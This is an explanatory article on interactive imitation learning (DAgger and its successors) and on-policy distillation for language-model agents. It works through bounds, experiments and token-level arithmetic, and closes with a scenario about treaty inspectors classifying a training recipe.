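# Interactive imitation and on-policy distillation: between supervised learning and reinforcement learning

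## What lies between copying demonstrations and learning from reward?

In interactive imitation, the model being trained, called the student, attempts a task, and a teacher (a person, a planning program or another model) labels or scores what the student did. On-policy distillation is the form that researchers now use with language models. The teacher is also a model, and the training signal comes from the probabilities it assigns to the words the student wrote. Both methods fall between supervised learning from demonstrations and reinforcement learning. In supervised learning from demonstrations, the student copies a record of someone else's good work. In reinforcement learning, it attempts the task and adjusts to a number that measures how well the attempt went. Interactive imitation also has the student make its own attempts, but it can use a teacher's guidance in place of a measure of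 success.

The idea dates back at least to 2011, when Ross, Gordon and Bagnell published DAgger (dataset aggregation), which is still the usual point of reference. The idea has come back because language models now work as agents over many steps, and one early mistake can spoil everything after it.

### A coding agent and its states

To introduce the vocabulary, suppose a shop's billing program produces totals that are a cent too low, and a coding agent (a language model that can operate a computer through tools) receives the bug report. On its first turn, the agent opens the file that computes the totals. On its second, it rewrites the line that rounds the price and accidentally deletes the line above, which another function needs. On its third, it runs the tests and gets an undefined-name error. On its fourth, it restores the missing line. On its fifth, it runs the tests again, they pass,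 and it submits the change.

The *policy* is the rule that gives the probability of each action at each point. Here the language model is the policy. The *state* is everything the policy conditions on when it chooses, which on the fourth turn means the bug report, the contents of the file, the agent's own edit and the error message. Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, write the state at turn t as

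sₜ = (x, a₁, o₁, …, aₜ₋₁, oₜ₋₁)

where x is the task, each a is an action (the agent's reasoning together with its tool call) and each o is the observation that came back from the environment. The whole sequence, from bug report to submission, is a *trajectory* or *rollout*. When it ends, a verifier can run the tests and record 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. That number is an *outcome reward*.

A language model writes each action token by token, a token being a word or a piece of one, so we can equally treat each token as an action and the text so far as the state. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) defines the state this way for plain text generation. For an agent, it adds the observations that tools return and whatever memory the model can see. A chatbot that writes a bad sentence changes only its own text, but an agent that deletes a line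 also changes the file, and later observations will depend on that change.

### Copying demonstrations

*Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) trains a model to predict the tokens of fixed example outputs. If those outputs are a teacher's trajectories, SFT amounts to *behavior cloning*, which is supervised learning of the teacher's actions in the states the teacher visited. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021) credits the method to work from 1989 onward and mentions a quadrotor that learned to fly down a forest trail this way. To clone a model that fixes billing bugs, a developer would have a strong model repair many such bugs, record every turn, and train the student to reproduce the record.

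In experiments by Li and colleagues, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on a teacher's successful runs roughly doubled a small 4-billion-parameter student's score on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues, from 11.2% to 22.9%.

A strong model fixes the rounding error without deleting the line above it, so its trajectories never contain the undefined-name error or its repair. The student deletes the line on its second turn, and from then on it is in a state that the demonstrations do not cover. It cannot learn from them that the deletion caused the error, or that restoring the line is a better response than rewriting the second function. Improving the teacher does not help and may make the problem worse, because a teacher that makes fewer mistakes demonstrates fewer recoveries.

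Most supervised learning avoids the problem because it assumes that training and test inputs come from the same distribution. In imitation learning, as *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) explains, the student's own policy determines which inputs it will meet. One mistake leads to an unfamiliar state, where further mistakes are more likely, so the student drifts away from what it saw in training. This mismatch between training and test inputs is called *covariate shift*, and in the worst case the resulting loss in performance grows with the square of the task's length. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, gives the example of a robot whose slightly misaligned grasp leads to observations that no longer resemble the demonstrations, and warns that a low imitation error does not guarantee success at the task.

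*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) argues that if the data contain no visit to a state, the learner knows nothing about the expert's policy there and has little choice but to act arbitrarily. That argument concerns the worst case, where nothing the learner knows about one state carries over to another. A language model may well guess how to repair an undefined-name error, because its pretraining text included many such errors along with their fixes. How much missing demonstrations hurt a language model's performance is therefore a matter of degree and has to be measured.

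Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, measured how far two students drifted from the expert they had been trained to imitate by behavior cloning, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They picked ten software problems, generated 50 rollouts per model, converted the history at each turn into a vector, and computed the distance between the students' vectors and the expert's. The distance dipped until about turn 10, rose sharply until turn 30 and then kept climbing. Samples of the expert's own runs stayed close to one another. Ten problems is a small sample, and a large distance doesn't necessarily mean failure, since two sound routes to a fix can look quite different. But in one trajectory the drift was harmful. The student spent 29 turns failing to find a bug. The expert then took over from the same history, found the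 bug, wrote and tested a patch, and solved the problem.

Li and colleagues used a more direct measure, the *reverse KL*, which is the gap between the student's and the teacher's token probabilities, averaged over the student's own choices. (The *forward KL* averages over the teacher's choices instead.) They evaluated it on the states that their 4-billion-parameter student reached in 100 software tasks. It fell from roughly 0.27 to 0.10 early in SFT, then rose to about 0.126 as training on demonstrations continued. The rise is modest, but it is in the direction the argument predicts, with more copying making the match slightly worse on the states the student reached.

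### Learning from reward

In *reinforcement learning*, the student practices on its own trajectories, so training naturally includes its typical mistakes. A developer would run the billing agent several times on the same bug report, test each result, and update the model to make the actions in successful runs more probable and those in failed runs less so. Here, *agentic reinforcement learning* means reinforcement learning on multi-step trajectories in which a model acts in an environment, though competing definitions exist.

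The reward lacks detail. A failed run earns a 0 whether the agent never found the right file or fixed the rounding perfectly and forgot one deleted line. The AI company Thinking Machines notes in *On-Policy Distillation* that each episode teaches a fixed number of bits, however many tokens the student wrote. Algorithms that compare a group of attempts at one task learn almost nothing when every attempt fails, as is normal for a weak student on a hard task.

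An outcome reward does have an advantage in that it reflects an action's consequences. An edit on turn two may look fine when the agent makes it, but if it breaks the tests and the agent never recovers, the whole run scores 0, and that score counts partly against the edit. *Credit across time* means adjusting an action for its effect on later states as well as for how good it looked when the agent took it. A teacher who judges each step on the spot may or may not account for those later effects.

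### Two choices, often run together

Behavior cloning and reinforcement learning differ in two independent ways that are easy to confuse. The first is the source of the trajectories that supply the training states. Training is *on-policy* if the current student produced them and *off-policy* if they came from another source. The second is the signal attached to those states, which can be *dense*, with feedback at every token or step, or *sparse*, with feedback once per trajectory.

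| Method | Whose trajectories supply the states | How often feedback comes | What the feedback is |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on demonstrations (behavior cloning) | Teacher's | Dense | The teacher's recorded actions |
| Reinforcement learning | Student's | Usually sparse | Success or failure at the task |
| Interactive imitation with action labels | Student's | Dense | What the teacher would have done there |
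| On-policy distillation | Student's | Dense | The teacher's probabilities for what the student wrote |

At turn four, the student has the error message in its context. Under DAgger-style interactive imitation, the trainer asks the teacher for the action it would take in this state, which is to restore the line, and the student learns from that action as a label. Under on-policy distillation, the student first writes its own next action. The teacher model then processes the same text and gives a probability for each token the student chose. From these the trainer computes a *teacher score*, typically the log-ratio of the teacher's probability to the student's. If the student began rewriting the second function and the teacher would have restored the line, the tokens that start the rewrite get low scores. Neither method requires checking whether the tests passed. *Dense Is Not Enough* (2026)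 describes the same distillation procedure for agents: the student acts in the environment for a limited number of turns, and the trainer evaluates a frozen teacher on the contexts the student visited.

Thinking Machines compares these methods to ways of learning chess. Reinforcement learning is like playing games without a coach and finding out only who won. Off-policy distillation is like watching a grandmaster play from positions a novice seldom reaches. On-policy distillation is like having a coach grade each of the novice's own moves, from blunder to brilliant.

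The teacher can be a second copy of the student, rather than a stronger model, if it is given information the student lacks, such as a worked solution, a demonstration or feedback on the attempt. Song and Zheng call this *privileged information* because the student will not normally have it when it is deployed. For the billing bug, the trainer could paste the correct patch into the teacher's prompt.

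Real training runs don't always fit the table's categories. Some use states from both teacher and student. Li and colleagues let the two take turns at random within one trajectory and reduce the teacher's share as training proceeds, while Lauffer and colleagues start each run with the student and let the expert finish it. A trajectory that was on-policy when the trainer collected it also becomes stale as the student changes, and Song and Zheng point out that rescoring it updates the signal but not the states. Reinforcement learning sometimes has a dense signal too, because some developers train a separate model to score every step of a solution. Density alone therefore cannot distinguish on-policy distillation from reinforcement learning. A clearer difference is whether the signal comes from a teacher's preferences or from success at the task.

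The number of scored tokens can also greatly overstate how much there is to learn from dense supervision. A response of N tokens gives N states, each with its own teacher signal, but *Rethinking Supervision Scaling in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) cautions that two different states can push the model's parameters in nearly the same direction. The teacher also has to guide the student after errors the teacher would never have made, and Song and Zheng note that even a capable teacher can mislead in those cases. Training on the student's states closes the gap in the demonstrations only if the teacher's judgment is reliable in those states.

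### The question for inspectors

Some AI policy proposals would limit development to tools and prohibit autonomous agents. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, wants to close the "gates" to AI that is smarter than humans, autonomous and general-purpose. His chapter *Engineering the future* would still permit controllable "Tool AI", including, with great care, systems that combine two of the three properties autonomy, generality and high capability. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) endorses an argument by Cohen and colleagues that nobody should develop agents that plan over long horizons far better than people can. Testing the finished model may not be enough to enforce such rules, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that stakeholders may want to know a model's training history as well as its behavior. Seven of the eight verification proposals compared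 in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) include on-site inspectors. Under the proposal by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, American and Chinese inspectors would check that the code for training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ arithmetic operations uses only techniques on an approved list, and each run would need their written consent before it began. Suppose the list left out agentic reinforcement learning because it is a standard way to turn a language model into an autonomous agent. An inspector then reads a *recipe*, the developer's declared account of the data, models, signals and stages of a run. It describes a student that works through thousands of coding tasks in a live environment, a teacher that scores every token, and no outcome reward. The inspector has to decide whether this counts as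 agentic reinforcement learning.

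## How does dataset aggregation work, and what does it guarantee?

The recipe in the inspector's hands pairs a student that acts with a teacher that responds to every step. DAgger is the best-known arrangement of this kind. In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, the DAgger paper that they presented at a conference in 2011, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) proved a limit on how far a student trained this way can fall behind its teacher. (The literature usually calls the student the "learner" and the teacher the "expert".)

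### The loop

In one of their experiments, a person steers a kart around a track in a racing game, and the student has to learn the steering from the image on the screen.

1. The person drives, and the trainer records each image together with the steering the person chose.
2. The trainer fits a first student to these pairs by ordinary supervised learning. So far this is behavior cloning.
3. The student drives. For every image that comes up, the person supplies the steering they would have chosen, but the student's steering moves the kart.
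4. The trainer adds the new pairs to all the earlier ones and trains a new student on the whole set.
5. Steps 3 and 4 repeat for a set number of rounds. The trainer keeps whichever student does best in validation.

Each retraining is plain supervised learning. Unlike in cloning, the images after a few rounds include karts drifting toward the edge or pointing the wrong way, each labeled with the steering that would bring the kart back.

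The trainer can also let the teacher take some of the turns. In round i, the teacher controls each step with probability βᵢ and the student controls it otherwise:

policy in round i = βᵢ × teacher + (1 − βᵢ) × student

The teacher labels every state, whether it or the student is acting. Usually β₁ = 1, so the teacher chooses every action in the first round and no initial student is needed. After that, β can drop straight to 0 or shrink by a constant factor each round (1, 0.5, 0.25 and so on). Mixing helps because a weak early student reaches states a better one would never visit, and a few actions by the teacher keep the run useful. Li and colleagues use this random turn-taking with software agents.

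The guarantee holds only if the average of β over all rounds approaches zero. In practice, β should fall fairly quickly, because even a small β adds up over a long task. The proof bounds how much the states visited in a mixed run can differ from those the student visits alone, and this bound is informative only once β is below 1/T, where T is the number of steps. In a 100-step task, halving β each round brings it below 0.01 in round 8, while multiplying it by 0.9 takes until round 45.

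### Why the trainer keeps the old data

Each retraining changes how the student drives, which changes the images it will meet, so the latest data always describe a student that the trainer has just replaced. Since the guarantees of supervised learning don't cover a shifting distribution, Ross and colleagues took theirs from online learning, a branch of theory in which a player makes a choice in each round and discovers its loss only afterwards. The losses may change from round to round in any way at all, even maliciously. The player's *regret* over N rounds is

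(1/N) Σ ℓᵢ(πᵢ) − min over π of (1/N) Σ ℓᵢ(π)

where πᵢ is the choice in round i and ℓᵢ is that round's loss. The second term is the loss of the best single choice in hindsight. A method is *no-regret* if this difference shrinks to zero (or below) as N grows.

*Follow-the-leader* picks, in each round, whatever would have had the lowest total loss so far. DAgger follows this strategy. Its choice in round i is the student πᵢ, and the loss ℓᵢ(π) measures how often a policy π would disagree with the teacher on the states visited in that round. Training on the pooled data finds the policy with the least total disagreement over all rounds to date. Duisterhof, Truong and Agrawal (2025), in *DAgger & Covariate Shift in IL*, their notes on a lecture by Bagnell, explain that the choice of policy stabilizes because each new batch makes up a smaller share of the data than the last. With equal batches,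 the twentieth round contributes a twentieth of the training set.

Suppose some policy the student could represent disagrees with the teacher on only a small fraction of all the states collected. Because regret vanishes, the average disagreement of the successive students, each measured on its own states, comes close to that fraction. At least one student must do as well as this average, so it imitates the teacher well in the states it visits itself, which cloning could not guarantee.

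Follow-the-leader needs a strongly convex loss, meaning one that is roughly bowl-shaped with a single lowest point. Ross and colleagues acknowledge that earlier reductions of this type did not need this assumption. It suits the linear models they trained, but deep neural networks do not satisfy it, so the theorem can guide work on language models but does not strictly apply to them. *Interactive Imitation Learning*, a set of course slides, describes a common variant that adds a penalty on the size of the parameters, for which regret in convex problems falls in proportion to 1/√N. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* points out that any no-regret method keeps the guarantee, so pooling the data isn't essential either. One such method is gradient descent on each new batch, which is how people often train complex policies.

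### Two bounds on the extra cost

Let J be the total cost of a run of T steps, each costing between 0 and 1. Take first a cloned student that disagrees with its teacher in a fraction ε of the states the teacher visits. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, put the quadratic worst case into a bound on its total cost:

J(student) ≤ J(teacher) + T²ε

Duisterhof and colleagues give a short derivation. At step h, the student errs with probability ε. After an error, it may remain in unfamiliar states where nothing limits its behavior, so the error can add a loss of 1 at each of the T − h remaining steps. Summing over all steps gives εT(T − 1)/2, which grows as T²ε.

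Ross and colleagues quote one such case from Kääriäinen, in which a model predicts a sequence and receives its own previous prediction as input. It errs with probability ε when the previous item is correct, but at test time its mistakes become inputs to later predictions. For ε = 0.01 and 100 items, his formula gives about 29 expected mistakes, compared with one if errors were independent.

DAgger's bound starts from a student that disagrees with its teacher in a fraction ε of the states *the student* visits. It also requires a number u, the most that one mistake can add to the teacher's remaining cost. To find it, compare two ways of continuing from the same state. In one, the teacher acts until the end. In the other, some other action comes first and the teacher takes over afterwards. The largest possible gap between their total costs, over all actions and all states the student can reach,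 is u. The bound is

J(student) ≤ J(teacher) + uTε

The bound can be proved with a series of imagined runs in which the student acts for the first t steps and the teacher acts for the rest. The teacher takes every action when t = 0, and the student takes every action when t = T. Raising t by one replaces one teacher action with a student action, in a state the student reached by itself. The two actions differ with probability ε on average, and when they do, the replacement adds at most u to the expected total cost. The T replacements together add at most uTε. No teacher takes over from the deployed student; the handover is used in the proof only to count the cost of each mistake separately.

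Let T = 100, ε = 0.01 and u = 2. The cloning bound on extra cost is 100² × 0.01 = 100, which is uninformative because a run of 100 steps can't cost more than 100 in total. The DAgger bound is 2 × 100 × 0.01 = 2, since the student makes one mistake per run on average and the teacher could recover from each mistake at an extra cost of at most 2.

Both figures are worst-case bounds. Using the same ε for both somewhat favors DAgger, because a student's own states are more varied than its teacher's and the same model may fit them less well. The margin is wide, though, since with u = 2 DAgger's bound reaches 100 only if the student disagrees with the teacher half the time. The full theorem also adds a constant that does not grow with T, and it requires a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT.

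All of this depends on u being small. Duisterhof and colleagues compare a walker on a flat field, who can correct a bad step at once, with a walker on a narrow ridge, who may misstep no more often but falls. On the ridge, one error can incur a cost of up to 1 at every remaining step, so u can be as large as T, and uTε becomes T²ε. In the example, the bound returns to 100. The teacher's labels for states after the fall don't help because no action there makes any difference. The student can improve only by erring less in the states before the fall, and the teacher's own demonstrations may already cover those. For the billing agent, a deleted line adds one extra turn. If the agent had destroyed the shop's only copy of its sales records, the teacher's advice could not restore them.

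### Earlier methods and the three experiments

DAgger simplified earlier, more cumbersome algorithms. Ross and Bagnell had proposed two of these in their 2010 paper. *Forward training* trains a separate policy for each time step, which is impractical for long tasks. SMILe begins with the teacher's policy and in each round shifts some probability to a newly trained one. The final student picks at random among many policies at every step, and some of them are bad. In *Search-based Structured Prediction* (2009), Daumé, Langford and Marcu presented SEARN, which blends old and new policies in a similar way. They designed it for problems such as labeling each word in a sentence with its part of speech. Unlike DAgger, SEARN trains on the loss that results from each possible action, which the trainer measures by letting the current policy complete the output.

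Ross and colleagues compared DAgger with these methods and with cloning in the racing game Super Tux Kart, on a track floating in space that the kart can fall off. The teacher was a person using an analog joystick, and the student was a linear model that set the steering five times a second from an image shrunk to 25 by 19 pixels. Each of the 20 rounds added one lap, or about 1,000 labeled images. Cloning did not improve with more data, because the teacher's laps were nearly all alike and contained few recoveries. The SMILe student still fell about twice per lap after 20 rounds. The DAgger student almost never fell after 5 rounds and never fell after 15. The game helps by putting a fallen kart back in the middle of the track, so even the worst mistake is recoverable.

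The second game, Super Mario Bros., is less forgiving because a collision or a fall can end the stage. The teacher was a planning program that could read the game's internal state and simulate the future exactly. The student received only its own last few actions and features of the current and recent screens. In distillation terms, the teacher had privileged information. The student used four linear classifiers, one for each of the left, right, jump and speed buttons. Every method received 5,000 labeled states per round for 20 rounds, and the score was the average distance covered on randomly generated stages about 4,200 to 4,300 units long.

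Cloning stagnated again, for a reason that is easy to picture. The planner always jumps well before an obstacle, so its demonstrations never show Mario pressed up against one. The cloned student would end up in that position and stay there. DAgger's student learned to free itself and averaged 3,030 units when β halved each round, or 2,980 when the teacher played only the first round. Ross and colleagues suspect that the small advantage of mixing came from the teacher freeing a stuck Mario during data collection, which spared the trainer thousands of near-identical images. With β shrinking by a factor of 0.9, learning was much slower, and scores were still rising at the end. (At that rate the teacher still makes about 13% of the moves in round 20.)

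DAgger beat SMILe and every setting of SEARN tested, but its distance of 3,030 is only about 70% of a typical stage, on levels the paper describes as fairly easy for an average human player. The guarantee allows this result because it is relative to the best policy the student's model can represent, and four linear classifiers may be unable to play like a planner that can see the future.

The last experiment tested handwriting recognition on about 6,600 words containing 52,000 characters. A linear classifier processed each word from left to right. Classifying every letter independently gave 82% accuracy. Adding the previous letter as an input, and always supplying the correct one in training, gave 83.6%. This is equivalent to cloning, because at test time the classifier must use its own prediction of the previous letter. Training with DAgger, on the classifier's own predictions, gave 85.5%.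 The gain is modest, as one would expect when most of the input is an image that earlier mistakes cannot change. SEARN at its best settings did about equally well.

In the second and third experiments, getting the teacher's labels took almost no effort, since a program or an answer key supplied them. Labels are also easy to get in many later applications. *Interactive Imitation Learning* describes an off-road racing car that learned to drive from cheap onboard sensors. Its teacher, available only during training, was a planner with expensive sensors and plenty of computing power.

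### Would better cloning do as well?

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, argue that theorists had overestimated the gap between cloning and interaction. They study cloning with the logarithmic loss, the standard loss for language models, which penalizes a student according to how little probability it gave the teacher's action. They analyze how likely the student is to depart from the teacher anywhere in a trajectory, whereas the older analysis counts errors step by step. Suppose that the teacher is deterministic, that the student's set of possible policies Π includes the teacher's, and that the same parameters serve every step. Then the shortfall is at most on the order of R·log|Π|/n, where R is the range of the total reward and n is the number of demonstrations. If every step can earn up to 1, R equals T and the shortfall grows linearly with T, as it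 does for DAgger when mistakes are recoverable. They also prove that no interactive method can improve on this for every set of policies, even when u = 1. In a simulated walking task and an Atari game, lengthening the task from 50 to 500 steps did not make the cloned student noticeably worse. Longer sequences did make it worse in a bracket-matching task for a small language model, which they attribute to those sequences requiring a more complex policy. The T²ε bound remains correct for a given error per step, but it is no longer a reason to expect quadratic losses from every cloned student. The new result depends heavily on the assumption that the student can represent the teacher, which the experiments guaranteed by giving both the same architecture. Foster and colleagues still expect interaction to help in practice, depending on the problem.

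That assumption often fails, for example when a small model imitates a large one. Rohatgi and Block (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, compare a student that cannot match its teacher exactly with the best policy it could have learned. Under next-token prediction, the ratio of the student's error to that policy's error grows with sequence length, and no next-token objective can make this growth slower than linear. According to *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026), cloning a teacher whose actions are corrupted by noise can require a number of demonstrations that is exponential in the task's length, while interactive learning needs at most a polynomial number. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) finds that cloning errors can also compound exponentially in control systems with continuous actions,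 such as robot arms, even when the system is stable.

How one counts the teacher's effort also matters. Foster and colleagues count whole trajectories, so labeling a run of 1,000 steps is one unit of work. Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, count labeled states. Their variant of DAgger runs the student, asks the teacher to label one randomly chosen state from the run, and updates the student immediately. It has a better guarantee than cloning as long as an interactive label takes much less than R/u times the effort of a recorded one. With R = 100 and u = 2, that means much less than 50 times the effort. On four simulated movement tasks of 1,000 steps, it reached a given level of performance with fewer labels than cloning, often far fewer on the harder tasks, and on several tasks it matched or beat cloning with half the labels. Like Foster and colleagues,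 Li and Zhang assume that the student can represent the teacher, so their result shows an advantage for interaction in the same setting.

### Replacing the teacher's label with a cost

DAgger treats all disagreements with the teacher equally, so taking a bend slightly wide and steering off a cliff each count as one error. Ross and Bagnell (2014), in *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning*, show how this can produce a bad policy. Once a car has left the cliff, the teacher keeps the wheel straight, which is very easy to imitate. A student that drives off immediately will therefore agree with its teacher at nearly every step, and a method that minimizes disagreement on the student's own states may learn that policy.

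Their remedy, AggreVaTe (aggregate values to imitate), replaces the teacher's action label with the teacher's expected future cost. The student performs the task up to a randomly chosen step and then tries an action, possibly a random one. The teacher finishes the run. The trainer records the state, the action, and the action's *cost-to-go*, which is the total cost from that step onward. As in DAgger, the trainer adds the new records to the old ones. It then fits a student that picks the action with the lowest expected cost-to-go.

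Suppose the billing agent has deleted the line and the chosen step is its fourth turn. If the action being tried is to restore the line, the teacher can finish the job and the tests pass. If the action is to submit the change as it stands, the run fails before the teacher can help. The trainer must run the tests to record that difference.

As the number of rounds grows, AggreVaTe's guarantee approaches

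J(student) ≤ J(teacher) + Tε

where ε is now the average avoidable cost per step, for the best policy the student can represent. The constant u has disappeared because each mistake enters at its actual cost, whereas DAgger's bound charges the worst possible cost for every one. The price is that somebody must define a cost for the task and measure it during training. In DAgger the cost appears only in the theorem, which holds for any cost between 0 and 1, and the trainer never has to know what it is. AggreVaTe puts it into the training data. The student also has to explore actions that neither it nor the teacher would have chosen, and the signal assigns credit across time. All three features are typical of reinforcement learning, although a teacher still finishes every run.

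Each run yields only one estimate of cost-to-go, whereas DAgger would get a label from each of the run's T steps, so Ross and Bagnell suggest training with DAgger first and refining the result with AggreVaTe. Cost-to-go can also mislead a student that is much weaker than its teacher. Suppose a short road to the goal runs between cliffs, and a longer road is safe. The teacher drives the short road without trouble, so its cost-to-go favors that road. A student that cannot steer as precisely will learn to take the short road and eventually fall, even though it could have managed the long one.

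The extra information can still be very useful. Foster and colleagues construct problems in which a student with access to the teacher's values needs only a handful of episodes, while a student with action labels needs arbitrarily many. The advantage disappears if the values are given only along the teacher's own trajectories, so it depends on interaction. *Understanding Off- vs On-Policy Distillation* (Di, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a related result by Viano and colleagues, in which a student that can represent the teacher's action values matches the teacher's performance even if it cannot represent the teacher's policy.

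In no-regret policy iteration (NRPI), Ross and Bagnell let the student finish the run. The trainer draws a starting state from a chosen distribution, tries an action, and measures the loss the current student goes on to incur. The starting states may come from a teacher, an older policy, or prior knowledge of the task. Ross and Bagnell present this version as reinforcement learning, and its update rule is the same as AggreVaTe's.

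| Method | Source of the states | Who finishes the run after the action on trial | What the trainer records | Task cost needed in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAgger | Student, sometimes mixed with teacher | No action on trial | Teacher's action in every state | No |
| SEARN | Current blend of policies | Current blend of policies | Cost of each possible action | Yes |
| AggreVaTe | Student, sometimes mixed with teacher | Teacher | Cost of the action tried | Yes |
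| NRPI | A chosen distribution, such as the teacher's states | Student | Cost of the action tried | Yes |

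## How does on-policy distillation turn a teacher's probabilities into training?

DAgger's teacher has to give the right action in every state the student reaches, which is tedious for a person. A language model is a more convenient teacher because a single pass over the student's output gives the teacher's probability for every possible next token at each position. The common versions of on-policy distillation use only part of this information, which limits what the student can learn.

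### Generalized knowledge distillation

*Distillation* means training a student model, usually a small one, to reproduce the outputs of a teacher model. Before 2023, most developers who distilled language models used fixed texts, either fine-tuning the student on the teacher's writing or training it to match the teacher's token probabilities on an existing dataset. In *On-policy Distillation of Language Models*, Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023) pointed out that training on fixed texts leads to the same covariate shift as behavior cloning. They treated the teacher as an interactive expert and credited the DAgger paper for the idea.

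Their method, generalized knowledge distillation (GKD), repeats four steps:

1. The trainer draws a random number between 0 and 1. If it is no larger than a setting λ, the student writes responses to a batch of prompts. Otherwise the trainer takes a batch of responses from a fixed dataset.
2. The teacher and the student both process these responses, and each gives its probabilities for the next token at every position.
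3. The trainer measures the gap between the two distributions at each position and averages over the response.
4. The trainer adjusts the student's parameters to shrink that average.

The setting λ is the *student data fraction*. At λ = 0 this is ordinary distillation on fixed texts, and at λ = 1 it is fully on-policy. On average, the trainer minimizes

(1 − λ) × (gap on fixed responses) + λ × (gap on the student's responses)

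The student data fraction λ is roughly equivalent to 1 − β in DAgger, although DAgger chooses between teacher and student at each step and GKD chooses once per batch. GKD also discards each batch after one update, while DAgger keeps training on all the data it has collected. Both methods train the student to match the teacher in the states it has just visited, and ignore how changing the student changes which states it will visit. Agarwal and colleagues left that effect out because training is then more stable and takes less compute. MiniLLM, a method from the same year, includes the effect and is therefore closer to reinforcement learning.

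The tests used T5, an older family of language models, with a teacher of about 3 billion parameters and students of 77, 250 and 800 million. Averaged over the three student sizes, on-policy GKD improved the students 2.1 times as much as the usual distillation methods did on summarization, 1.7 times as much on translation and 1.9 times as much on grade-school arithmetic. With 5% of the summarization data and no reference summaries, it beat two rival methods that used the full dataset and its reference summaries. In arithmetic, increasing the share of student-generated data beyond a quarter generally helped. Agarwal and colleagues first gave every student supervised fine-tuning, because the teacher's feedback is useful only when the student's output is already passable.

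### Scoring only the tokens the student wrote

GKD compares full distributions, which for a modern vocabulary means about 150,000 probabilities per model at every position. A lighter version uses only the token the student wrote. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Li, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) calls this the most common implementation in earlier work. *Top-k* distillation falls between the two, comparing the models on a short list of, for example, 16 likely tokens.

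Thinking Machines published its procedure for the sampled-token version in October 2025:

1. **Sample.** The student responds to a batch of prompts, and the trainer records the log-probability it gave to each token it chose.
2. **Query the teacher.** The teacher processes the same text in one forward pass and returns its own log-probability for each of those tokens.
3. **Subtract.** The teacher's log-probability minus the student's is the token's teacher score.
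4. **Update.** The trainer makes tokens with positive scores more probable and tokens with negative scores less probable, in proportion to the score.

The second step takes little compute because a model can process every position of an existing text in parallel. Writing new text has to be done one token at a time, but the student, the smaller model, does all of it. The trainer can also score a response before it is complete, which is impossible with a reward for the final answer. Many reinforcement learning programs already subtract a reference model's log-probabilities to keep the student from drifting away from that model, so a developer can switch to distillation by changing one line to name the teacher as the reference model.

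Each score affects only its own token. Thinking Machines acknowledges that also counting the scores of later tokens would be more mathematically correct, but found that this did not improve results.

One of its examples is a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan, where the correct answer is zero because they melt. The 4-billion-parameter student treated the question as plain arithmetic. The teacher, a much larger model, answers it correctly. The heaviest penalties fell on the tokens that began a wrong line of reasoning. The wrong final answer drew no penalty because it was predictable from the preceding text. The teacher's score measures how likely the teacher was to produce a token in that context, not whether the token was correct.

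### One token in detail

Suppose the billing agent has just seen the undefined-name error and is about to write the first word of its plan. To keep the arithmetic short, assume there are only three possible words.

| Token | Student's probability | Teacher's probability | Teacher score | Term in reverse KL | Term in forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| rewrite | 0.6 | 0.1 | −1.79 | 1.08 | −0.18 |
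| restore | 0.3 | 0.8 | +0.98 | −0.29 | 0.78 |
| rerun | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total, before rounding | 1 | 1 | | 0.78 | 0.61 |

The score for "rewrite" is the natural logarithm of 0.1/0.6. Both divergences add up such log-ratios, with different weights. Reverse KL weights them by the student's probabilities, so most of it comes from "rewrite", which the student often writes and the teacher rarely would. Forward KL weights them by the teacher's probabilities, so most of it comes from "restore", which the student writes too seldom. A student can bring reverse KL fairly low by settling on one or two continuations that are likely under the teacher and dropping the rest. To bring forward KL low, it has to give some probability to everything the teacher might write. (Usage varies, and Armandpour, Ilhan and colleagues (2026), in *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation*, call the student-weighted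 version "forward".)

The choice between forward and reverse KL matters most when the student is too small to match the teacher. According to Agarwal and colleagues, forward KL can then make the student assign probability to poor tokens, while reverse KL tends to give better but less varied text. Neither was best on every task. Reverse KL was much better for training a model to follow instructions, but forward KL did well in arithmetic.

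The sampled-token method uses one row of the table at a time. Six times in ten the student writes "rewrite" and the score is −1.79, three times in ten it is +0.98, and one time in ten it is 0. The average is −0.78, which is the reverse KL with its sign flipped, so the score is an unbiased estimate. A single draw can still mislead. Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *When Students Fail to Learn from Teachers*, write out what one update does to the *logits*, the raw numbers that a model converts into probabilities. Each token's logit changes by

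learning rate × score × (s − student's probability)

where s is 1 for the sampled token and 0 for all others. If the student wrote "rewrite", the changes are −0.72, +0.54 and +0.18, times the learning rate. "Restore" gains the most, as it should, but the teacher's preference for it played no part in this update. Had the teacher's probabilities been 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, strongly favoring "rerun", the score for "rewrite" would still have been −1.79, and "restore" would have gained just as much. What the bad token loses goes mainly to whatever else the student already favored. The trainer learns that the teacher likes a token only when the student happens to write it.

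Over many draws these errors average out, as long as the right token is not too rare. With the teacher that favors "rerun", the average changes are −0.36, +0.03 and +0.33, so the average update moves the student toward the teacher's choice. But if the student gives the right token a probability of 0.001, it will write that token only about once in a thousand attempts.

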